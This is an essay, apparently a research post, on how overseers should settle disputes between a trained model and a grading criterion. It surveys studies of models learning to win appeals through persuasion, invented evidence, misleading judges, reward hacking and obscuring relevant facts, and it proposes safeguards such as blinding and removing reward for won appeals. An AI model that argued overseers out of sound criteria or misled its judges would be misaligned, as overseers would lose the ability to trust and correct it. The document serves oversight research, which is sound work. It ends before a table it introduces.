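### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Because the layperson can't rely on their own opinion of the subject, Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

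A layperson who understands an argument's premises can check directly whether they support the conclusion. For example, the overseer can read the Task Force's recommendation and see that it covers a man of 62. When the premises are too technical, the layperson can still judge indirectly by watching the exchange. If one expert can rebut every point and the other can't, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing more. Language models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so fluency is almost worthless as evidence here. The exchange is also lopsided, because a criterion is often a single line with no argument, and its author may not be there to defend it.

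Agreement from other experts helps only if they don't simply repeat one another. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ mean that the first and the second expert believe it. Goldman shows that the second expert adds evidence for the claim only if

$$P(Y\mid X,\,H)\;>\;P(Y\mid X,\,\text{not }H)$$

If a follower adopts 80% of a leader's opinions whether or not they are true, the follower's agreement adds no evidence that the leader is right. The same goes for copies of one policy, or for physicians who all learned the same outdated guideline. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose the leader carefully, since that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

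Third-party appraisals of the physician and the model are hard to compare. The physician's licence certifies general competence but not knowledge of a guideline that changed in 2022. The model's benchmark scores often come from criteria much like the disputed one, so they partly measure how well it agrees with specialists.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A specialist may want to protect a reputation, or may have earned a prize for writing a question that models fail. A policy can be biased too, because training has rewarded some of its habits and its developer gains from high scores. An overseer can change or remove the policy's scoring and ask the same question again, but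 cannot ask a specialist again with their reputation no longer at stake.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best source of evidence about which expert to trust. A layperson today can't check a prediction that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right earns trust. The policy seems to have an advantage here, because an overseer can quickly test it on a thousand questions with verified answers, and few specialists have a comparable record. But training keeps changing the policy, so last month's record may not apply to the current model. The policy may also have seen the questions before, and a high score on easy questions is weak evidence that it is right about the hard ones on which it contradicts a specialist.

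Medicine also has few predictions that can be checked as clearly as the prediction of an eclipse. If the man skips aspirin and never has a heart attack, that does not prove the advice was right. The most relevant evidence is how earlier disputes between this model and these specialists ended, but a third party has to settle those disputes.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem. It describes two broad approaches to the problem, assessing the issue oneself or assessing the reliability of the people testifying. An overseer with a budget can instead hire more experts, who can assess the medicine themselves. How much weight their verdict deserves depends on how they reach it.

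### How to run an adjudication

Adjudicators should solve the task before they see either answer. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, did this with 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Two specialists reviewed each case separately and then agreed on a diagnosis. They saw the ward's diagnosis only after that, and a language model's diagnosis last. The specialists who re-checked CMT-Benchmark took a similar precaution.

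In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to find errors in solutions to physics problems, and sometimes supplied a false answer as "known correct". When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a model working without an answer had found the exact step where the solution went wrong. Given the matching false answer, the models accepted the solution in 98 of those cases.

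False answers also raised the models' rate of objecting to sound solutions by 58 points. In 83% of the new objections, the model objected to a step in the reasoning rather than to the conclusion. An adjudicator who reads a false criterion first may therefore find a plausible fault in a correct answer. Physicists may resist false criteria better than these models did, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar weakness among 46 physicians who used a model's advice.

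The overseer should also hide which answer came from the model. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that four models conformed more to answers labelled as coming from human experts, even when those answers were wrong. Small changes to the label also had an effect in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026). Four models were 4 to 6 points less likely to reverse a decision when the label added that the expert might be wrong, and two models were about 4 points more likely to reverse it when the label mentioned a track record. A model that adjudicates the aspirin dispute might therefore favour the physician's answer just because it is labelled as a physician's. If one answer is a terse line from a rubric and the other is a polished paragraph, someone should first rewrite both in the same style and at about the same length, because removing the names won't be enough to hide their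 sources.

The criterion's author shouldn't judge the dispute, since the author may have a reputation to defend and probably still holds the belief behind the criterion. A colleague of the author may not be independent either. For the aspirin criterion, a physician who follows current preventive guidelines would be a better choice than someone who trained alongside the author. Models can also be biased towards their own work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers although it wasn't told whose they were, and its rankings of the tools correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' rankings. Bassett and colleagues found no such preference among three model judges, but those judges could compare each answer with a specialist panel's diagnosis.

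Besides "criterion right" and "policy right", adjudicators need the options "both defensible", "neither right" and "can't tell". Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because the answer depends on an assumed maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer used $10^7$, but $10^6$ is an equally standard choice. The right verdict there is "both defensible", and the criterion should be changed to accept both answers. Adjudicators who can't tell which answer is right should say so. In Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts checked chatbots' answers for factual errors, and in 12% of their judgments they said they needed to do more research. Without that option, some of them would have guessed, and nobody could have distinguished those guesses from real verdicts.

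Finally, the sample should include answers that passed. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) looked at 31 answers that four model judges had all accepted, and the stricter of two clinicians rejected eight of them. Human reviewers miss errors too, and in Cecil and Freedman's study a single first reviewer caught only about a fifth of the errors in the final reference labels. Mixing in passed answers without marking them also keeps adjudicators from assuming that every item contains a mistake. Bassett and colleagues combined 139 cases chosen largely at random with 161 chosen because the models disagreed with the ward.

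### Medical experts and fact-checkers

Cecil and Freedman also compared adjudication by medical experts, who relied on their training and judgment, with adjudication by fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and divided them into sections. Human reviewers and GPT-5 checked the sections for factual errors. The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudication, nearly all because the reviewers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Some sections went to two adjudicators of the same kind.

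Both groups found errors in most of these sections, so two adjudicators would often agree by chance. The last column below shows the estimated rate of chance agreement, based on the share of sections each group judged to be wrong.

| Adjudicators compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two medical experts | 81% | 80% |
| Two fact-checkers | 67% | 62% |
| A medical expert and a fact-checker | 73% | 67% |

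The adjudicators' 81% agreement rate is almost exactly what chance would produce. The study tested only disputed sections, and adjudicators might agree more on ordinary ones. But disputed items are the ones an overseer needs to settle, and a single expert's verdict on them is weak evidence.

The medical experts also found errors more often than the fact-checkers did. In 18% of sections, only the medical expert found an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checker did. Clinical experience may reveal errors that no published page addresses. But the adjudicators also read comments from the earlier reviewers and from GPT-5, and the medical experts, who didn't have to look for evidence, may have trusted these comments more than the fact-checkers did. Cecil and Freedman leave both explanations open.

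For the aspirin criterion, a fact-checker would probably find the 2022 recommendation, which a physician might not know about. The physician is more likely to notice that a man who has taken aspirin for ten years is a different case. An overseer who has the resources should use both, and treat the question as unsettled if they disagree.

### Masked verdicts on physics solutions

Before their experiment with false answers, Yeadon and colleagues had to decide which solutions contained errors. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists checked 174 of them. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237 and produced their own labels.

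For solutions that had both sets of labels, the two sets agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. When both marked a first wrong step, they marked the same one only 51.4% of the time. The overseer will therefore probably get more agreement by asking adjudicators whether this man should start aspirin than by asking where the policy's reasoning fails.

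The study's lead author set the labels of 42 solutions by resolving the disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label. These included 16 of the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning, so the labels relied most on one person's judgment where errors were hardest to find. The lead author also consulted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so models still had a part in the decisions even though the source of each label was hidden.

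### Nine exam answers and forty proofs

Two other studies had models adjudicate, and neither side won clearly. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that breaks an answer into steps, requires a justification for each, and withholds the answer if a step fails. The system certified answers to 105 of 185 questions from the repaired version of Humanity's Last Exam, and nine of these differed from the answer key. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic voted on each dispute twice, once with the answers anonymous and once with them labeled. A side won only if it got at least three votes both times. The system won two disputes, the key won one, and six were ambiguous.

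The labels hardly changed the totals. When the answers were anonymous, the system got 16 of the 36 votes and the key got 7. With labels, they got 15 and 9. But on two of the nine questions, the labels changed whether either side reached three votes. On one of these, the system won 3–0 with one abstention when the answers were anonymous, but trailed 1–2 with labels. An overseer with only one dispute to settle therefore can't rely much on the small average effect.

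The six ambiguous cases also differ from one another. On one question, the judges split two against two in both rounds, so another judge might help. On another, all four judges chose neither side in both rounds, which suggests that the question needs rewriting.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared human grades with those of three cheap models on 1,000 proofs. The models' combined verdict, which was a pass only if all three passed the proof, differed from the human grade on 121. GPT-5.5 then graded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades, and agreed with the human on 22 and with the models on 18. Proofs that the models had passed and the human had failed were overrepresented in this sample. Adjusting for this lowers the human's share from 55% to about 52%, which is close to an even split.

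Many of these disputes came from the grading scale. Humans could give any score from 0 to 7, while the models had to choose 0, 1, 6 or 7. A proof needed at least 6 to pass. Of the 45 proofs that only the models passed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. The models could not give those scores, so a proof they considered mostly right but incomplete had to get either 1 or 6. An overseer should check for such mismatches before asking who knows more mathematics.

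In the MMLU study, by contrast, the answer key was wrong in every resolved dispute, but it was known to contain many errors. Saldivar and Slivinski used questions that experts had already cleaned, and Grayzel's disputes were often about how strictly to grade. The source of a dispute can therefore matter more than the models' capability.

### Blinded comparisons of physicians and models

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, compared OpenAI's o1 with two senior physicians on 76 emergency cases. Two other senior physicians scored the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who had written them. With only the information available when the patient arrived, o1 included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By the time of admission,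 the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

The masking mostly worked. When Brodeur and colleagues asked the raters whether each list came from a human or an AI, one answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. But the first rater identified the source correctly in 15.2% of all ratings, so nearly all of this rater's guesses were right, and some lists evidently contained clues to their source. The two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time, so the verdict on any one case is much less certain than the averages.

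Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study's task was to give a second opinion, not to treat patients in real time. That limits what the study shows about emergency care, but an adjudicator's task is close to giving a second opinion on a written case.

In the Johannesburg study, when the models' diagnoses differed from the ward's, the specialist panels sided with the models more often. Bassett and colleagues then asked their most senior panels to review 20 cases in which the models' diagnoses differed most from the first panels', and report that the models' diagnoses did better. This is some evidence that a model can be right when a careful expert consensus is wrong. But the senior panels could see who had made each diagnosis, and 20 cases chosen for extreme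 disagreement can't show how often this happens.

### Keep, drop or check

Settling a dispute over a criterion takes time, and training may continue in the meantime. The overseer has to decide whether to keep the criterion, drop the whole task from training, or pay to have the criterion checked.

Suppose that keeping a wrong criterion costs 4 units, dropping a sound one costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If the criterion is wrong with probability $P$, keeping it costs $4P$ on average and dropping it costs $1-P$. Dropping is cheaper once $P$ passes 20%. More generally, if keeping a wrong criterion costs $K$ and dropping a sound one costs $D$, the overseer should drop it when

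$$P>\frac{D}{K+D}$$

A check that always finds the truth removes all of the expected loss, so it is worth the smaller of the other two options' expected losses. The table shows this value for the four invented policies from the discussion of base rates.

| Policy | $P$ | Cost of keeping | Cost of dropping | Better without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9% | 0.36 | 0.91 | keep | 0.36 |
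| Strong, with gaming | 28% | 1.12 | 0.72 | drop | 0.72 |
| Strong, has learned many of the wrong answers | 44% | 1.76 | 0.56 | drop | 0.56 |
| Strong | 70% | 2.80 | 0.30 | drop | 0.30 |

A check is worth the most, 0.80, when $P$ is exactly 20% and the overseer has no reason to prefer either option. It is worth less for the strong policy because dropping the criterion is already likely to be right.

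Real checks are imperfect. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored the same answers agreed 67% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but suppose a check is right 95% of the time, whether the criterion is wrong or sound. At a $P$ of 28%, the overseer then keeps a wrong criterion 1.4% of the time, with a loss of 4, and drops a sound one 3.6% of the time, with a loss of 1. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.63, from 0.72 to about 0.09. A check that is right only 67% of the time reduces it by 0.11.

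When $P$ is 70%, a check that is right 85% of the time can't change the overseer's decision. Even if the adjudicator calls the criterion sound, there is a 29% chance that it is wrong, which is high enough that the overseer should drop it anyway. The check would have to be right more than about 90% of the time to make a difference.

Bassett and colleagues put the cost of their two-specialist panels at about $40 per case. When $P$ is 28%, a perfect check at that price pays for itself if one unit of cost is worth at least $56. The check could easily be worth its price for a criterion that scores thousands of answers during training, since one check covers all of them.

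The rule is safe only if the policy can't influence $P$. Otherwise, the policy could get rid of sound criteria by writing objections persuasive enough to push the overseer's estimate past 20%. The overseer should therefore estimate $P$ from audited samples of similar disputes and leave the policy's argument for the adjudicators to judge.

### Who bears the cost

If a developer keeps the false aspirin criterion, the harm falls on people who follow the model's advice and bleed, though they had no part in the decision. If it drops a sound criterion, the developer bears most of the immediate loss because it gives up a useful training task. It also pays for any check. A developer that considered only its own losses might set $K$ at 1 instead of 4. The threshold for dropping a criterion would then rise to 50%, and the developer would keep the disputed criteria at 28% and 44% that it would drop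 at $K = 4$.

In testing, however, the developer can benefit from dropping the criteria that its model fails, because this raises the score it can publish. It could avoid this temptation by reporting the score both with and without the disputed items.

The harm from a mistake also differs between criteria. If a criterion penalises answers that recommend a dangerous overdose, dropping it could harm patients, while keeping a slightly faulty version might only make the model too cautious. If the harms are reversed, so that dropping a sound criterion counts as 4 and keeping a wrong one counts as 1, the overseer should keep the criterion unless $P$ exceeds 80%. Someone who represents the patients should help set these numbers before anyone knows which criteria the model has failed.

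## Can a model argue its overseers out of a correct criterion?

Adjudicators may accept a policy's objection to a criterion and waive it. If the waiver also restores the lost points, training reinforces the argument that convinced them, whether or not it is true. The policy could then become better at winning appeals without giving better medical answers.

### How training can favour persuasion

Suppose a policy answers 100 hard questions whose criteria are all sound. It gets 20 right and appeals the other 80 verdicts. Hurried adjudicators wrongly accept 30% of the appeals, or 24. The policy then earns full reward for 44 answers, more than half of them through an appeal.

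Appeals may also be easier to improve than answers. Learning the current advice on aspirin helps only with questions about aspirin, but the policy can use the same appeal, that newer evidence has made the criterion outdated, on almost any question. Suppose further training raises the number of correct answers to 25 and the share of appeals accepted to 60%. The adjudicators now accept 45 of the 75 appeals, so 70 answers earn full reward, 26 more than before, although only five more answers are correct.

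If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $a$ the share of appeals accepted, the average reward is

$$R=c+(1-c)\,a$$

A small increase in $c$ raises the reward by $1-a$ times that increase, and a small increase in $a$ raises it by $1-c$ times that increase. These factors are 0.7 and 0.8 at the start, and 0.4 and 0.75 by the end. Being right adds much less reward by the end because the adjudicators would have excused most of the wrong answers anyway.

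*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of drift in a game based on trials at London's Old Bailey court. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor and argues for conviction from a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model plays the juror and gives its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward is the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror started at 10%, 100 training steps raised the average change achieved by a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor from 49 to 86 percentage points. The number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

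After training, the prosecutor used false information in nearly every game against the sceptical juror and in 73% of games against a neutral one. Overseers therefore can't protect themselves just by being hard to convince. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the prosecutor was rewarded for persuasion whether it was honest or not.

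Later versions of the prosecutor were also worse at recognising invented claims as false, even when Wei and colleagues asked about the claims outside the game. A test of sincerity could therefore miss such claims.

### What human evaluators accept

The Old Bailey juror was a model, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports a similar effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to maximize a reward that stands in for human approval. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

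For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
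|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's real accuracy barely changed. The table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results don't come from a change in which questions the model failed. Evaluator carelessness doesn't explain the results either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

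After training, the model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had found deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on this model.

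These models are small and old by current standards, and the evaluators were not specialists with time to research a question. The evaluators also judged answers, not objections to a criterion. But an adjudicator who reads a model's appeal faces much the same task, and many adjudicators are also short of time.

### Do experts resist faulty advice?

Specialist training helps people resist a model's errors, but it does not fully protect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors.

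The physicians who received faulty suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only three of their six suggestions were wrong, so if their scores on the other three cases were unaffected, they lost about 28 points on the faulty ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

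The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

A good track record can make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Goldman's advice to trust the expert with the better record is sound on average, but a layperson who follows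 it can be misled on the items where that expert is wrong.

Seeing a model's reasoning may not protect overseers from being misled by a biased response. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave their own answers and then saw a model's. When the model's response was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them its reasoning did not reduce the effect. But the estimates are very imprecise, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

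*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists did better. They identified clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, and the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it can't include hallucinations they overlooked. The model also corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about a hallucination. Rewarding a model for winning the argument would discourage such corrections.

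The faulty advice in these trials came from researchers or from a model's ordinary mistakes, not from a model trained to win appeals, so the results may understate how persuasive such a model's arguments could be.

### Model judges

Developers could use a language model as the adjudicator, since it costs little and doesn't tire, but it can also be misled. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained very small models on school mathematics problems, with a reward from judges that could not see the correct answers. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the trained model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Even this judge accepted a fluent solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

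An argument can sway a judge without being designed to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that ordinary plausible explanations changed their judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a small Qwen judge accepted 57.8% of answers to a set of factual questions, although only 23.2% were correct. It accepted even more when it also saw the reasoning behind them. A chain of reasoning can start from a false premise and still be consistent after that.

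An expert label's influence on model judges can also be hard to notice. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o did not mention the label when it explained its verdicts, so an overseer reading those explanations would find nothing wrong with them. If a policy's appeal presents its claim as the view of leading specialists, a model adjudicator may give the claim extra weight without checking who holds that view.

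### Argument as an aid to truth

Adjudicators who refuse to hear arguments would also miss the good ones. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped the honest side could point out the flaw in a false argument, so that the judge would only have to check that flaw rather than solve the whole problem. Researchers compare this method, called debate, with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. If a policy appeals against a criterion and no one argues the other side, the appeal is a consultancy.

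*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, tested debate on questions about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy. So persuasiveness can help a judge find the truth when both debaters are persuasive and one is honest. But part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting a passage the judge couldn't see, since the benefit shrinks when the judge can read it.

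*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics and programming. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently more accurate than when they answered without hearing any argument. According to the paper, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the models chose their own side instead, debate was less likely than consultancy to reinforce wrong answers.

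Later results vary with the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). With two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

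Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that fall. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. This is another reason to collect adjudicators' verdicts before they talk to each other.

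### Arguments too tangled to check

Debate works only if the judge can check the flaw that the honest side points out. Suppose a policy defends a false claim with a 200-step argument in which one step is wrong. A judge with time to check ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step fails, and can then only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of equal length, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

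The problem also arises without debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments found that many of the errors people made after hearing a single advocate came from the advocate obscuring the relevant evidence. An advocate can do this without saying anything false. For example, an appeal on the aspirin criterion could bury the patient's age under ten accurate paragraphs about trials in younger people.

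*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests having the models work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. In the aspirin dispute, one such point might be whether the Task Force's 2022 recommendation covers a man of 62 with no cardiovascular disease, which an adjudicator can check in minutes. Some disputes can't be reduced this way. For example, deciding how much bicarbonate to give in the first four hours requires weighing several risks at once.

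### When a second model should defend the criterion

If the criterion's author is absent, a second model could reply to the policy's appeal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when such a critic helps. One model proposed and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judgments in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

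In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are easy to test on problems with known answers.

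The successful critics mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They did not make judges reject noticeably more correct ones. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This suggests that an overseer needs only one short reply to each appeal instead of a long exchange.

The critic should also be free to agree with the policy. If the aspirin criterion is false, a critic that must defend it will have to rely on the 2016 recommendation or something worse, while one that can concede may report the 2022 recommendation. But rewarding the critic for winning can train it not to concede. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a solver and a critic together, using a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash for both and a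 weaker model as the judge. The critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions.

Training with the critic still worked better than training without one. Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, so the developers did not have to know when to stop training.

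The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, as the judge favoured length. With a weaker judge, even a limited critic often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. This critic learned slowly, although a version that only had to classify solutions soon did so accurately. A model may therefore correctly classify a criterion as sound and still be unable to convince the adjudicator.

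### Safeguards

One way to limit persuasion is to show adjudicators the evidence without the model's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people recruited online check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this people saw. They looked most closely at 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

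People who saw only the search results and quotations, with the assistant's verdict hidden, were right 79.3% of the time when that verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

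In a later round, after the raters had become better at the task, quotations no longer helped them, and showing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy. The raters were not specialists, so a physician who already knows the literature may resemble the practised raters more than the beginners.

The quotations also came from an assistant with nothing to gain from the verdict. If the policy chooses them and earns points when the criterion is waived, its selection becomes part of the persuasion. Wen and colleagues saw their model support wrong answers by quoting the passage out of context. Someone other than the policy should therefore select the evidence.

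Adjudicators should also record a verdict before they read the appeal, which fits with solving the task first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier findings that making an initial decision can reduce over-reliance on AI advice, and the record also shows what the appeal changed. But the protection is only partial. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions on science, logic and probability before discussing each one with a model that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback, a model that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%.

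Adjudicators rarely get such feedback, because nobody knows the answer to a real dispute. An overseer can provide it by mixing in test disputes with known answers. In some, the criterion should be sound and the appeal persuasive but wrong. In others, the criterion should be false and the appeal correct. If all the test appeals are correct, adjudicators will develop the kind of trust that misled the radiologists. The current version of the model should write the appeals, since training may have made it more persuasive than earlier versions.

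The results also help estimate how often criteria waived in real disputes are wrong. Suppose 28% of disputed criteria are wrong and adjudicators waive 90% of those. If they also waive 10% of the sound ones, 78% of the criteria they waive are wrong. If they instead waive 65% of the sound ones, about the rate at which Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers after training, only 35% are wrong, which is little more than the 28% among all disputed criteria. Fifty planted disputes with sound criteria are enough to distinguish these two waiver rates, because a rate of 10% would then have a margin of error of about 8 points.

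The most direct safeguard is to give the policy no reward for winning a dispute over a criterion. The overseer can correct the rubric for later tasks but leave the disputed answer out of training, whatever the adjudicators decide. Training then doesn't directly reinforce the argument. Developers may still select for such arguments if they compare several versions of a policy on the revised rubric and keep the one with the highest score, since that may be the version that argued its criteria away.

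Penalising failed appeals is a weaker substitute for removing the reward for successful ones. If a successful appeal earns 1 point and a failed one loses 4, appealing raises the expected score whenever the chance of success exceeds 80%. This discourages weak appeals, but not a false one that convinces adjudicators nine times out of ten. Removing the reward also has a drawback, because the policy no longer learns to report real errors, though it may still report them if instructed to. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, some models cheated much less when they could ask for human help with a faulty test.

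### The cost of not listening

An overseer who worries about being persuaded may dismiss a model that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may never have asked the model the right question.

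Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies find that people distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts distrust it most. This distrust does less harm when people are often right where the model is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgments improved accuracy by 0.4 points over the AI alone.

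The loss from refusing appeals depends on how often the disputed criteria are wrong. The table gives the total loss for 100 disputes under the policies invented earlier. It uses the same invented losses, 4 units for keeping a wrong criterion and 1 for dropping a sound one. Both careful and easily persuaded adjudicators waive 90% of wrong criteria, but the careful ones also waive 10% of sound criteria and the easily persuaded ones waive 65%.

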